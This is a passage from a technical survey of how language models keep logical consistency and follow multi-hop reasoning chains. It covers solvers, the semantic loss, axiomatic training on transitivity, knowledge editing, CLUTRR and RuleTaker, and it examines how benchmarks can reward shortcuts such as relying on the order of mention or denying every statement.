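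*Language Models with Rationality* (2023), by Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues, also has the model supply the statements. For each candidate answer, their system REFLEX prompts the model for statements that would imply it, then for statements that would imply those, and so on. REFLEX then asks the model whether it believes each statement, and a solver resolves the conflicts in the resulting graph. This raised consistency by 8 to 11 percentage points without reducing overall accuracy.

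### Why a solver can follow a chain of any length

A solver can be given the six claims about a World Cup team, from winning the tournament down to surviving the group stage, and the five implications between neighbouring claims. There are 64 ways to label the six claims true or false, but only seven satisfy all five implications, one for each stage at which the team's run could end. If the solver labels winning the tournament as true, it must label the other five claims as true too.

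The solver does not need a separate link from winning the cup to surviving the group stage, because any labelling that satisfies the five stated links also satisfies the ten implications derived from them. The same is true of a chain of any length. In a chain of n claims, only n+1 of the 2ⁿ possible labellings satisfy every link.

When links have finite weights, the solver can break one if the model's conflicting answers have high enough weights. Suppose the model answers that Argentina won the cup and that Argentina did not survive the group stage, each with weight 0.9, and favors neither answer on the four claims in between. If the weakest link has weight 0.8, the solver breaks it and keeps both answers, because the penalty for breaking the link is 0.8 and the penalty for changing either answer is 0.9. The result is the same whether the chain has five links or fifty. Length matters only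 because a longer chain is more likely to contain a weak link, or one that the inference model has missed.

The solver can reason only through claims that are in the graph. If the claims about the final and the semi-finals are missing, ConCoRD's inference model might still recognise directly that winning the cup implies reaching the quarter-finals.

None of this changes Macaw's weights, so the model will still give the old answer if asked the same question outside the system. Solving a chain about football doesn't help it with tax law either, where someone would have to supply or estimate new links. The repaired answers may even conflict if the solver handles them in separate batches. When a repaired system does well on long chains, it is because of the solver and the quality of the links.

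### Training with the semantic loss

Calanzone, Teso and Vergari (2024), in *Towards Logically Consistent Language Models via Probabilistic Reasoning*, tried to train the model itself to satisfy the constraints. They call the resulting models LoCo-LMs. Training minimizes a semantic loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that a constraint holds. They calculate that probability from the model's probabilities for the individual statements, treating the statements as independent.

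An implication from A to B fails only if A is true and B is false. The loss is therefore

−log(1 − p(A)(1 − p(B)))

Suppose p(A) = 0.9 and p(B) = 0.3. The implication holds in three cases:

- A and B are both true, with probability 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27.
- A is false and B is true, with probability 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03.
- A and B are both false, with probability 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.07.

These add up to 0.37, so the loss is −ln 0.37, or about 0.99. Raising p(B) to 0.9 reduces the loss to 0.09, and lowering p(A) to 0.1 instead reduces it to 0.07. The model can therefore reduce the loss just as well by rejecting a true premise as by accepting its conclusion.

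Calanzone and colleagues deal with this by adding known facts to the constraint. If A is known to be true, the only remaining case is that A and B are both true. That case has a probability of 0.27 and a loss of 1.31, and lowering p(A) increases the loss. The loss is −log p(A) − log p(B), the ordinary training loss for two statements labelled true. The rule therefore supplies a label for B, much as transitivity augmentation supplies one for a derived example. If A is known to be false, the implication holds regardless of B, and the loss gives no information about B.

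The t-norm losses in the previous section treat each implication as a separate judgment, so a model can accept all the short implications in a chain and still reject the long ones. The semantic loss uses the probabilities of the claims themselves, and a claim such as "Argentina survived the group stage" is the same whether the chain reaches it in one hop or five.

This difference allows a stronger guarantee for long chains. Suppose the model is certain of the first claim, and the probability of breaking each link is at most 0.1, which corresponds to a loss of about 0.105. The second claim must then have a probability of at least 0.9, and the third at least 1 − 0.1/0.9, or 0.889. For later claims, the minimum probability levels off at about 0.887, however long the chain is.

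The guarantee disappears if the probability of breaking a link can exceed 0.25, because the minimum then eventually falls to zero. At 0.3, the minimum drops below one half after three hops and reaches zero after six.

The calculation also requires a low loss on every link in the chain. As with the t-norm losses, training on the whole chain achieves this but rules out a test of depth extrapolation. Low loss on the training chains also does not guarantee low loss on new ones.

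### One hop from the training facts

Calanzone and colleagues trained Macaw-Large on BeliefBank facts about seven entities and tested it on 12,636 facts about 85 others. Of the 1,072 training facts, 796 can serve as the premise of a rule (antecedents) and 276 appear only as conclusions (consequents). In the main experiment, the model trained on the antecedents and on the rules applied to the seven entities. For example, it would train on "an albatross is a bird" and "if an albatross is a bird, it can fly", but not on a separate label for "an albatross can fly". The test included both antecedents and consequents for the new entities.

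| Training of Macaw-Large | Training facts | F1, antecedents | F1, consequents | F1, all | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.52 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| None, answers repaired by ConCoRD | 0 | – | – | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Plain fine-tuning on antecedents | 796 | 0.13 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.72 |
| Semantic loss on antecedents and rules | 796 | 0.79 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| Plain fine-tuning on a random 10% | about 107 | 0.55 | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.90 |
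| Semantic loss with a random 10% | about 107 | 0.45 | 0.97 | 0.89 | 0.93 |
| Plain fine-tuning on a random 75% | 804 | 0.85 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| Semantic loss with a random 75% | 804 | 0.79 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.98 |

With the antecedents and rules, the semantic loss did better than ConCoRD on both measures, and the trained model needs no solver when it answers. It also scored 0.96 against 0.03 for plain fine-tuning, but that comparison is misleading because the 0.03 depends a lot on the choice of training facts, not only on the absence of rules. Plain fine-tuning on only about 107 random facts reached 0.91.

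The model trained with the semantic loss also received more information than the plain model. Whenever a training premise was true, the rule effectively labeled its conclusion as true, and the plain model never received those labels. A fairer comparison would be plain fine-tuning on the premises and all the conclusions that the rules produce from them. The experiment did not include this, so we can't tell whether the loss itself adds anything beyond the derived labels.

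Only one implication separates the antecedents from the consequents, and the consistency score also checks one implication at a time. The test applies the same general rules to new entities, so a model could do well by learning that birds can fly and recognising that a new animal resembles the birds in its training data.

Calanzone and colleagues state a similar condition. They conclude that logical structure can generalize to the new entities, assuming the training and test domains overlap enough, and they compare the model's internal representations of the entities to assess that overlap. In their longer follow-up paper, *Logically Consistent Language Models via Neuro-Symbolic Integration*, Calanzone, Teso and Vergari (2025) again attribute the good results to the high similarity between training and test facts.

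The longer paper has two experiments that come closer to testing several hops. In one, the researchers trained Llama 2 7B on properties of six general categories, such as dogs and boats, and tested it on 432 narrower ones that should inherit those properties. For example, if dogs can bark and a beagle is a dog, then a beagle can bark. Training raised F1 from 0.21 to 0.72, although two worked examples in the prompt raised the original model's score to 0.47. The model has to use what it already knows to connect beagles to dogs, so this could count as a two-hop inference. But beagles are also very similar to dogs in general, and that similarity alone might produce the same answer.

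The other experiment used EntailmentBank, a collection of science arguments laid out as trees. In one tree, "the ice melts" and "melting is a kind of phase change" imply that the ice undergoes a phase change. Combined with the premise that phase changes do not change mass, this implies that the mass of the ice stays the same. Calanzone and colleagues tested the Llama models they had trained on BeliefBank, without further training, on 302 trees up to five levels deep. The original model became less consistent as the trees got deeper, up to a certain depth. The models trained on implications were more consistent than the original at every depth.

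The consistency score treats each step of a tree separately, although Calanzone and colleagues compare the trees to multi-hop reasoning. It counts a violation when the model accepts all the premises of a step but rejects its conclusion, and does not measure whether the model can get from the leaves to the root. Every statement in the trees is labeled "true", so a model that answers yes to everything would get a perfect score. The results suggest that gains in single-step consistency can carry over to another dataset, but they do not establish that training on short chains teaches models to follow longer ones.

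### Consistency by denial

Answering no to everything is just as consistent, because a model that never accepts a premise never breaks an implication.

Implications are weak constraints. As *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints* points out, a model that labels statements at random satisfies an implication between two of them three times in four, and a transitivity rule over three of them seven times in eight. By the paper's calculation, satisfying an implication provides only 0.415 bits of information, and satisfying a transitivity rule 0.193 bits. Satisfying a rule that exactly one of two statements is true provides a full bit.

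The conditional violation rate only partly corrects for this. It is undefined if a model rejects every premise, and if the model rejects nearly all of them, the rate depends on the few it accepts.

The plain fine-tuned Macaw in the table above, for example, was trained on facts that were about 90% false, and Calanzone and colleagues found that it tended to call everything false. Its F1 fell from 0.81 to 0.03, while its consistency fell only from 0.83 to 0.72. Someone who looked only at consistency would think the model had become moderately worse, not useless.

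Consistency can even rise while accuracy falls. When Calanzone and colleagues used plain fine-tuning to train Macaw on 5% of the facts and tested it on the training entities, its F1 fell from 0.78 to 0.69 while its consistency rose from 0.82 to 0.90. After plain fine-tuning, Llama 2 7B's F1 on BeliefBank also fell, from 0.27 to 0.21, while its consistency with its own answers on implications rose from 0.45 to 0.76.

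Solvers have the same weakness. Suppose a claim has ten known consequences and the model wrongly labels two of them false. The solver can flip those two answers, or it can label the original claim false, which satisfies all ten implications at once. Central claims are at particular risk because they have more consequences for the model to get wrong. Mitchell and colleagues reduced the problem by giving more credit when a premise and its conclusion are both true than when the premise is false, which consistently improved ConCoRD's results.

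Kassner and colleagues tried to discourage the rejection of statements by adding backward rules, which go from a property to the animals that have it. One such rule is "if X has a tail, X is a dog or a cat or …", which lists all the animals that have tails. Rejecting every statement still satisfies these rules, but they penalize denying that a poodle is a dog while accepting that it has a tail.

A constraint on negation excludes universal denial altogether. It requires that exactly one of "an albatross is a bird" and "an albatross is not a bird" be true, so a model that answers no to both breaks it. Calanzone and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B with different sets of constraints and got very different results:

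| Training of Llama 2 7B | F1 | Self-consistency, implication | Self-consistency, negation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.27 | 0.45 | 0.34 |
| Negation only | 0.22 | 0.14 | 0.48 |
| Implication with known facts | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Both | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.82 |

The model trained on implications scored nearly perfectly on accuracy and implication, yet it almost always gave a statement and its negation the same answer. Training on both implication and negation constraints fixed most of these contradictions but lowered F1. A model can therefore score high on one logical rule without being logically consistent in general.

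A claim about consistency should therefore come with a measure of factual accuracy, such as F1, as well as how often the rules applied.

Changes in the premise can also complicate comparisons between models. In *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints*, larger models did worse on both simple implications and transitivity. The share of implications that Gemma 3 satisfied better than chance fell from 79.7% for the smallest model to 45.2% for the 12-billion-parameter one. On average, the smallest model gave the conclusion a higher probability than the premise, while the largest gave it a lower one. The largest model might, for instance, give a higher probability to "a golden retriever is a dog" than to "a golden retriever is a mammal". The paper warns against concluding that larger models are worse reasoners. It also argues that implication losses may be too weak to replace ordinary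 next-word training, though it does not test this by training models at scale.

### Implications that the model generates itself

BeliefBank and the LoCo-LMs both need rules from outside. In *Deductive Closure Training of Language Models for Coherence, Accuracy, and Updatability*, Akyürek, Akyürek and colleagues (2024) had the model produce its own. The model starts from seed statements, which can be trusted documents or statements it has generated, and generates further statements that follow from them or contradict them. The method then estimates which of all these statements are true, taking their logical relations into account, and fine-tunes the model on the ones it selects.

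The procedure resembles REFLEX, except that the corrected beliefs are stored in the model's weights. Accuracy improved by 3 to 26% across three datasets. The gains come at least partly from training directly on conclusions. If the model writes out a conclusion three hops from a seed and then trains on it, it can later answer correctly by recall alone. Testing whether the model learned to follow chains would require held-out conclusions that appear nowhere in the generated text.

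### Whether an edited fact reaches its consequences

Knowledge editing, which changes a single fact in a trained model, is another way to test whether beliefs are connected. If someone edits a model so that it names a new British prime minister, its answer to who is married to the prime minister should change too. That answer requires two hops, and the edit changed only the first fact.

Zhong, Wu and colleagues (2023) built a test of such questions in *MQuAKE*, with chains of two to four hops. The editing methods they tried were good at making the model repeat the new fact, but the edited models failed badly on the multi-hop questions. Their alternative, MeLLo, keeps the new facts in an external memory and has the model break each question into single steps and check every step against that memory. MeLLo worked much better, but like a solver it leaves the weights unchanged.

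In *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023) examined a wider range of consequences using RippleEdits, a benchmark of 5,000 edits. For example, a model that learns that Jack Depp is the son of Johnny Depp should also conclude that Jack is the brother of Lily-Rose Depp. Established editing methods often failed to produce such changes, and stating the new fact in the prompt gave the best results. Calanzone and colleagues likewise note that neither editing methods nor ordinary fine-tuning guarantees that a change spreads to logically related facts.

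In *PropMEND* (2025), Liu, Durrett and Choi trained an auxiliary network to adjust each edit so that the edited model could also answer multi-hop questions about the new fact. This nearly doubled accuracy on the harder multi-hop questions in RippleEdits. The advantage over other methods was much smaller for entities and relations that were not in the auxiliary network's training data.

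## Testing on chains longer than those in training

Work on consistency losses and belief graphs mostly checked one or two implications at a time. Vashishtha and colleagues trained a model on chains of 3 to 6 items and tested it on chains of 7 to 15, with every link stated in the prompt and no written steps before the answer. Their best result on 15-item chains was 87%, where guessing would give 50%. The model may have learned to apply transitivity repeatedly, but a model could also get this score in simpler ways.

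### Training on three to six items

Vashishtha and colleagues call their method axiomatic training, because the model learns a rule from many examples of its use. They trained a small transformer (67 million parameters, 12 layers) from scratch, so it had no prior exposure to the task. The 175,000 training examples are yes-or-no questions about chains whose elements have random names of one to three characters.

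The chains come in two kinds. A forward chain reads "A causes B. B causes C. C causes D." In a flipped chain, the program reverses each link with probability one half, which might give "A causes B. C causes B," where neither A nor C causes the other. One training set had only forward chains. Two others mixed both kinds, and the mixed-training results below come from the set with 132,000 forward and 42,000 flipped examples.

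The choice of position encoding, which tells the model where each word stands in the prompt, also affected the results.

| Training | Position encoding | Forward, 7 items | Forward, 15 items | Flipped, 7 items | Flipped, 15 items | Fully reversed, 6 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward only | None | 99% | 87% | 61% | 53% | 13% |
| Forward only | Rotary | 96% | 79% | 65% | 55% | 20% |
| Mixed | None | 98% | 66% | 93% | 73% | 91% |
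| Mixed | Rotary | 99% | 78% | 97% | 71% | 98% |
| Mixed | Learned | 99% | 68% | 95% | 77% | 96% |
| Mixed | Sinusoidal | 97% | 56% | 92% | 59% | 94% |
| GPT-4, no examples in the prompt | – | 95% | 89% | 98% | 86% | 92% |

The model that does best on long forward chains scores close to chance on long flipped ones. It gets 13% on fully reversed chains of six items, a length it trained on. A model that had learned transitivity would not do much worse than chance just because the links point the other way.

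### Answering from the order of mention

In a forward chain, one item causes another exactly when the prompt mentions it first. A model could therefore answer "yes" if the first item in the question appears before the second in the prompt, and "no" otherwise. This rule gives the right answer for every pair in a forward chain of any length, so the model never needs to follow a link. Training only on forward chains cannot discourage the rule, because it fits every training example.

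Vashishtha and colleagues do not work out how the rule would score on reversed chains, such as "B causes A. C causes B. D causes C." B appears before A, so the rule gets that pair right. It gets every other pair wrong, including C and B, even though the prompt states that C causes B. A chain of six items has 15 pairs, so the rule would score 1 in 15 if all pairs were equally likely to be tested, or 1 in 5 if the questions covered only neighbouring items.

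| Items in the reversed chain | Prediction, all pairs equally likely | Prediction, neighbours only | Actual score (forward-only training, no encoding) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 33% | 50% | 41% |
| 4 | 17% | 33% | 24% |
| 5 | 10% | 25% | 18% |
| 6 | 7% | 20% | 13% |

The actual scores lie almost exactly halfway between the two predictions at every length. This fits a model that relies on order of mention and a test with more questions about neighbours than a uniform draw would produce. Four scores are too few to prove this explanation, and those of the forward-only model with rotary encoding (59%, 26%, 22% and 20%) fit it less well, though they also fall far below chance for chains of four or more items.

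Mixed training makes order of mention an unreliable cue, and models trained this way score 91 to 98% on reversed six-item chains. Vashishtha and colleagues say the training data contains no fully reversed chains, but flipping links at random sometimes reverses a whole chain. They count about 12,000 fully reversed chains in their other mixed set, which has 73,000 flipped examples. At the same rate, the set used here would contain about 7,000. The high scores show that the models no longer rely on order of mention alone, but not that they generalized to a new structure.

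Even with mixed training, a model can use an easier method than following the chain. If the prompt lists the links in order, the model can find the two items and check whether any link between them points the wrong way. This method gives the right answer for flipped chains of any length, and the model can check all the links at once.

A method that relies on the links between two items standing between them in the prompt fails when the sentences are shuffled. Vashishtha and colleagues tested shuffled versions of flipped chains with up to nine items. The mixed model with rotary encoding scored 86% at six items, a length within the range of training, 82% at seven and 76% at nine. On flipped chains of seven items with the sentences in order, it scored 97%. So a good part of its success on long chains depends on the links appearing in order in the prompt.

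### Chain length and hop count

Most questions about a long chain can require no more than five hops, the most that training covered, because short implications outnumber long ones. Of the 105 pairs in a 15-item chain, 60 are at most five hops apart. If the test draws pairs uniformly, a model that always gets those right and guesses on the rest would score 79%.

Vashishtha and colleagues report accuracy by number of items but not by number of hops. The table compares their results on forward chains with the score of a hypothetical model that cannot extrapolate.

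| Items | Pairs within five hops | Perfect to five hops, guessing beyond | Mixed training, rotary | Forward only, no encoding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 95% | 98% | 99% | 99% |
| 8 | 89% | 95% | 98% | 98% |
| 9 | 83% | 92% | 90% | 89% |
| 10 | 78% | 89% | 85% | 90% |
| 11 | 73% | 86% | 84% | 90% |
| 12 | 68% | 84% | 87% | 93% |
| 13 | 64% | 82% | 78% | 87% |
| 14 | 60% | 80% | 86% | 93% |
| 15 | 57% | 79% | 78% | 87% |

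The mixed model averages 87% over the nine lengths, the same as the imaginary model, so its overall accuracy gives no reason to think that it extrapolates. It might still do better than guessing beyond five hops if it also makes some errors on shorter chains.

The forward-only model does better, averaging 92%. If it were perfect up to five hops, its 87% at 15 items would mean it got about 70% of the longer implications right. But a model could also get this score by relying on the order in which the items are mentioned, and the results on reversed chains suggest that this model does.

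The scores on reversed chains suggest that the test favours neighbouring items, which would raise the imaginary model's score further. Six of the seven sample transitivity questions that Vashishtha and colleagues print are about two items joined by a stated link. The sample for 15-item forward chains asks whether the first item causes the second, which the first sentence of the prompt answers. If half of the questions were about neighbours and the other half were drawn uniformly from all pairs, a model that guessed beyond five hops would score 89% at 15 items, higher than any of the trained models did.

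The scores also don't fall steadily. Several models, including GPT-4, do worse at 13 items than at 12 and then recover at 14. Some test sets were probably harder than others, perhaps because they contained more distant pairs.

Flipped chains are even less informative about long implications. For one item to cause another five links away, all five links must point the right way, which happens one time in 32. A flipped 15-item chain has 26 true implications on average, and 14 of them are the stated links. Only about 15% of such chains have any true implication longer than five hops. Vashishtha and colleagues suggest that short paths explain why all the position encodings do fairly well on these chains.

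A model could do well on flipped chains without combining any links. Suppose the answer to half of the questions is "yes", and a model answers "yes" only when the prompt states the link word for word. It would get all the "no" questions right, along with the 54% of "yes" questions that ask about a stated link. Its overall accuracy would be 77%, as good as the best of the mixed models at 15 items.

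A better test would report accuracy separately for each number of hops. In a 15-item forward chain, 45 pairs are six or more hops apart, and a model that cannot extrapolate should get about half of those right. The test should ask each question in both directions and shuffle the sentences, so that a model can't succeed by always answering yes or by relying on the order in which items are mentioned. This requires different test questions but no new training.

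### Graphs with branches

An item in a real causal system often has several causes and several effects. Vashishtha and colleagues tested this case with random graphs. They measured branching as the number of links divided by the number of items, which is below 1 for the training chains and averages 1.4 or 2 for the test graphs.

| Model | 5 items | 8 items | 10 items | 12 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
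| Forward only, rotary (1.4 links per item) | 72% | 68% | 66% | 62% |
| Mixed, rotary (1.4 links per item) | 88% | 79% | 72% | 68% |
| Mixed, rotary (2 links per item) | 81% | 74% | 70% | 68% |
| GPT-4, no examples (1.4 links per item) | 95% | 90% | 88% | 86% |

Scores fall as the graphs grow, but the mixed model already makes errors on graphs with five items. That is fewer items than in training, so length can't be the cause of those errors.

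The five-item graphs with two links per item have ten links and ten pairs of items. If that ratio holds for each graph, every pair has a stated link, so the prompt contains the answer to every question. The mixed model still got 19% of the questions wrong, while GPT-4 scored 98% on these graphs. The mixed model seems to have trouble finding the relevant sentence in a prompt with an unfamiliar structure, even when it doesn't have to combine links.

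### Position encoding and prompt length

A transformer looks at all the words of a prompt in parallel, so it needs some way to tell their order. The four options in the study do this differently:

- Learned encoding trains a separate vector for each position. Positions beyond the longest training prompt never get any training.
- Sinusoidal encoding computes a fixed vector for each position from sine and cosine waves, so it has a value for any length.
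- Rotary encoding rotates the model's internal vectors by an angle that depends on position, so that comparing two words reflects how far apart they are.
- With no encoding, the model can still work out the order, because it processes each word using only the words before it.

The best position encoding depends on the training data and the direction of the chain. Among the mixed models tested on 15-item chains, rotary encoding is best on forward chains and learned encoding is best on flipped ones, while sinusoidal encoding is worst on both. With forward-only training, models without position encoding do better than those with rotary. Vashishtha and colleagues reported in the first version of their paper, from July 2024, that their best model had no position encoding, but the later version recommends rotary.

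The later version's appendix still lists a score of 85% on forward chains of 14 and 15 items as a strength of the mixed model without encoding, but its results table gives 71% and 66%. The figures in this section follow the table. Anyone quoting the study should check which version and model a number belongs to.

The mixed model with rotary encoding also did poorly with longer names. When Vashishtha and colleagues replaced the short names with names of eight to ten characters, it scored 51% on forward chains of only three items. A model trained the same way without position encoding scored 100% on those chains and 69% on chains of nine items.

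Prompt length does not explain this failure. The model reads names one character at a time, so a three-item prompt with long names has about 60 tokens (the units a model reads). The rotary model scored 78% on 15-item prompts with two-character names, which are longer, at about 90 tokens. It appears to have learned something specific to short names. A trainer who chose the encoding only by its accuracy on long chains would not notice this problem.

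The number of layers can also limit how many steps a model completes before it answers. *Limit Analysis for Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning Tasks with Information Propagation Rules* (2025) works out this limit for transformers that must follow a sequence of links in a single pass. In theory, a three-layer model can manage four steps if the links come in a suitable order, but not five. Measured accuracy was 46.1% at four steps and 25.1% at five.

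The four steps come from the formula 2^(L−1), where L is the number of layers. For 12 layers it gives 2,048, so the model of Vashishtha and colleagues should have enough layers for 14 hops, at least when the order is favourable. But given the 46.1%, a model may not learn everything its layers allow.

### Family relations

Researchers had been training models on short chains and testing them on longer ones for years before axiomatic training. *CLUTRR* (Sinha, Sodhani and colleagues, 2019) introduced a benchmark of short stories about families. Each story states some relations, and the model must work out how two people are related. It chooses from about 20 relations, such as aunt or grandson, so a bias toward answering yes or no cannot help.

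The task differs from plain transitivity because the relation changes along the chain. For instance, the father of someone's mother is their grandfather. The model has to learn a table of such combinations and apply it repeatedly.

Sinha and colleagues trained models on stories with two or three relations, using 5,000 stories of each length, and tested them on stories with up to ten. They held back some of the wordings and some of the combinations of relations for the test. They also trained a graph neural network, which received the relations as a graph instead of text. On stories with two and three relations, this network scored 100%, while the best text model, built on BERT, scored 67%.

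Accuracy fell steadily with length for every model, including the graph network. Adding stories with four relations to the training data helped them all. When the test reused wordings from the training stories, the text models came close to the graph network, so much of their difficulty came from reading unfamiliar sentences. But the graph network, which took no text as input, also got worse on longer chains.

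People showed a similar decline when they worked quickly. Crowdworkers spent an average of 83 seconds per puzzle, and their accuracy fell from 85% with two relations to 41% with six. Trained participants who had pen, paper and unlimited time solved every puzzle.

Hop count can overstate the difficulty here too. *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (2026) gives a five-hop example in which Kenneth's wife has a son, that son has a son called Jim, and Jim's brother has a brother called Juan. The correct answer is that Juan is Kenneth's grandson. The marriage and the two brother links don't affect this answer, so a model could reach it by counting two generations down and identifying Juan as male.

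Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2023) separated reading from composition more sharply than earlier work. In *Improved Logical Reasoning of Language Models via Differentiable Symbolic Programming*, a language model extracted the relations from a story, and a separate program combined them using rules learned during training. To test the program alone, the researchers gave it the correct relations, trained it on chains of length two and three, and tested it on chains of length four to ten. It scored 98.8%, while the graph network scored 39.1% under the same conditions.

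Like the solvers in belief graphs, this program can apply the same rules at every step of a chain, but learned them from the training data. The graph network also trained on every two-relation combination it needed, but evidently didn't learn a procedure it could keep repeating.

With stories as input, the full system scored only 61% across all lengths. Zhang and colleagues attribute most of its failures to the extraction step, which was right for 84.7% of single relations. If every extraction had to be right and errors were independent, average accuracy on chains of two to ten relations would be about 40%. The system did better, probably because it processes overlapping parts of the story and some errors do not change the answer.

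Long CLUTRR stories remain difficult for some recent systems. *Attention at Absolute Zero* (2026) describes a method that learns composition rules from a model's written reasoning and corrects steps that violate them. On stories with 8 to 10 relations, this method scored 62% with a 4-billion-parameter model and 75% with GPT-5.4. The paper's own system, which adds a reasoning component to a language model, solved every story of five to ten relations when given the relations as a graph. When given text, it did worse than the leading reasoning models, which write out their steps.

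### Rules and proofs

A second line of work tests deduction from facts and if-then rules. A question's depth is the number of rules needed to answer it, so at depth zero the prompt states the answer as a fact. *Transformers as Soft Reasoners over Language* (2020), known for the RuleTaker dataset, trained transformers on such problems in simple synthetic English. The models reached 99% accuracy overall and up to 95% on questions deeper than any in training.

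This result is much better than the graph network's on CLUTRR, and it shows that a direct-answer transformer can do well on deeper questions in some settings. But "up to" marks the highest score, and scores vary with how deep the training questions were and how much deeper the test questions are.

The results are very different when the training questions require no rule applications. Zhang and colleagues trained RuleBert, a language model fine-tuned on rules, only on questions of depth zero and tested it on questions up to depth five. Their own system used the same training data but passed the extracted facts to its reasoning program.

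| Depth | RuleBert | Language model with reasoning program |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98.4% | 100% |
| 1 | 54.8% | 100% |
| 2 | 75.2% | 98.4% |
| 3 | 64.0% | 89.2% |
| 4 | 69.9% | 88.1% |
| 5 | 72.3% | 100% |

RuleBert already fails on questions that need only one rule, so its problem is not the length of the chain. It does better at depth five than at depth one, whereas accumulating errors would make it do worse. The questions at different depths probably differ in other ways, such as how often the answer is "true".

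A model can also score well on logical questions by fitting regularities in how a program generates the questions. In *Can Transformers Reason in Fragments of Natural Language?*, Schlegel, Pavlov and Pratt-Hartmann (2022) trained transformers to recognise valid inferences in restricted forms of English. The models did surprisingly well, but closer analysis suggested that they had fitted superficial patterns in the data rather than learned the underlying logic.

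## Checking whether the model composes or matches patterns

A model can get a two-hop conclusion right without combining the two links. It may have learned that questions with a certain word usually have the answer "yes", or that correct conclusions share words with the prompt. *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers is Reasoning through Shortcuts* (2025) notes that studies of latent multi-step reasoning often overlook such shortcuts. Yanaka and colleagues used the two main methods for detecting them. They tested models on examples where the shortcut and the correct reasoning give different answers, and they checked whether scores fell when they removed something from training that the correct reasoning needs.

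### Two links, four combinations

The experiment uses 30 verbs that take a whole sentence as their object. Half are like "know", where "someone knows that S" implies S, and half are like "hope", where "someone hopes that S" does not imply S. The second link comes from 1,000 pairs of image captions, S and T, where S implies T in about half of the pairs.

The training data contains each link separately:

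- "Someone realized that a boy was playing a guitar" implies "A boy was playing a guitar".
- "A boy was playing a guitar" implies "A kid was playing a guitar".

The model must then judge whether "Someone realized that a boy was playing a guitar" implies "A kid was playing a guitar". Training includes no combined examples, so this tests composition on examples the model has not seen. The conclusion follows only if both links hold, and the four combinations of links holding or failing are about equally common.

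| "Someone knows/hopes that S" → S | S → T | Correct answer | BERT | People | Rule that checks only the verb |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holds | Holds | Follows | 100% | 98.8% | 100% |
| Holds | Fails | Does not follow | 8.9% | 98.8% | 0% |
| Fails | Holds | Does not follow | 100% | 44.9% | 100% |
| Fails | Fails | Does not follow | 100% | 99.6% | 100% |
| Overall | | | 77.2% | 85.5% | 75% |

BERT had learned the individual links, scoring 99% on new single-link examples of the first and 89% on those of the second. But it wrongly accepted about 91% of the combined conclusions in which only the first link held. In one example, the premise was "Someone remembered that a cat was playing with a device" and the conclusion was that a boy was enthusiastically playing in the mud.

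The last column shows how a model would score if it answered "follows" for verbs like "know" and "does not follow" for verbs like "hope", without comparing S with T. BERT's overall score of 77% is barely higher. Yanaka and colleagues conclude that BERT judged each combined example by its similarity to the first-link examples in training. The pattern stayed the same when they varied the opening of the sentence ("Some economists know that…") and when they flipped 10% of the first-link labels.

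People made a different mistake. When told that someone believed a man was jumping off a low wall, they often accepted that a man was jumping a wall. They seem to have judged the inner sentence and ignored "believed". The overall scores, which are eight points apart, don't show that people and BERT fail on different combinations.

A model can improve even on the difficult combination by using a shortcut. In a second version of the test, with generated sentences containing "and", "or" and "not", BERT scored 0.4% on that combination. Adding a large general inference dataset to the training raised its score to 60.5%, but the errors suggested that the models now tended to answer "does not follow" whenever either sentence contained a negation. On the captions, where that cue was less useful, the same addition brought BERT only to 22.3%.

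### Leaving one link out of training

Yanaka and colleagues then added some combined examples to the training data, introducing verbs like "know" one at a time. With four verbs, BERT scored 100% on the whole test. An LSTM, an older type of network, needed twelve. A few of these examples seem to have taught BERT to combine the inferences.

Training the model again without any of the S → T examples still improved its accuracy on the combined examples. Joining two links requires both, so this gain is not evidence that the model joins them.

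The combined examples can replace the missing link because, with a verb like "know", the answer to the combined question is always the same as the answer for S → T. The full set of 30,000 combined examples uses each of the 30 verbs with each of the 1,000 caption pairs, so the test probably repeats caption pairs from the added examples with a different verb. A model could then learn the answer for a caption pair with "know" and reuse it with "realize". A stricter test would hold out the caption pairs as well as the verbs.

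With the first link left out, by contrast, accuracy improved on every combination except the one where the first link fails and the second holds. This makes sense because the added examples all used verbs like "know", and only the first-link examples could have taught the model that "hope" is different. So the first-link examples helped, but the model could use them to sort verbs into two groups without following a chain.

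A random split would have hidden all of this, because BERT scored 100% on all four combinations when Yanaka and colleagues trained it on 90% of the combined examples and tested it on the other 10%.

The result matters for transitivity augmentation because that method also adds combined examples to the training data. Accuracy on similar combined examples should rise whether the model has learned to join links or has only learned what combined examples look like. Asai and Hajishirzi's experiments on "what if" questions don't show which it learned, because all four runs they compared kept the original questions in the training data. A further run could keep the derived question about tsunamis and weathering but drop the original question about moist wood and weathering, and do the same for every other derived question. If the gain on new combined questions remained, it would not be evidence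 that the model joins links.

The gain may still be useful to someone who only needs correct answers to two-hop questions, but it is much less useful for longer chains. A model that cannot combine basic patterns has to learn each combination separately, and the number of combinations grows exponentially with chain length.

Withholding a link can show that a gain does not depend on joining links, but the test has two limitations. The model might still join the links when it has both. It may also know the missing link from earlier training. Mehrafarin, Eshghi and Konstas (2024), in *Reasoning or a Semblance of it?*, gave models science questions that each require two facts, and varied how many of the facts were in the prompt. Flan-T5, a 2022 model from Google, scored 99% with both facts, 94% or 95% with one, and 79% with neither. When one fact was missing, the model may have remembered it,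 especially since its training had included this dataset. Using invented names and facts avoids this problem.

Mehrafarin and colleagues also shuffled the words within each fact, which barely changed the scores of Flan-T5 or LLaMA 2. The models could rarely restore the original order when asked to, so they were probably not repairing the sentences internally. Removing the words that the facts shared with the answer lowered accuracy by 14 to 34 points, which suggests that the models got many answers by matching keywords.

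### One logic, two ways of sampling problems

*On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2022) found a similar failure when the prompt states every fact and rule. Its SimpleLogic problems list adjectives that apply to Alice and give rules such as "if smart and cautious, then sad". The model must decide whether another adjective follows. Solving a problem takes zero to six steps of reasoning.

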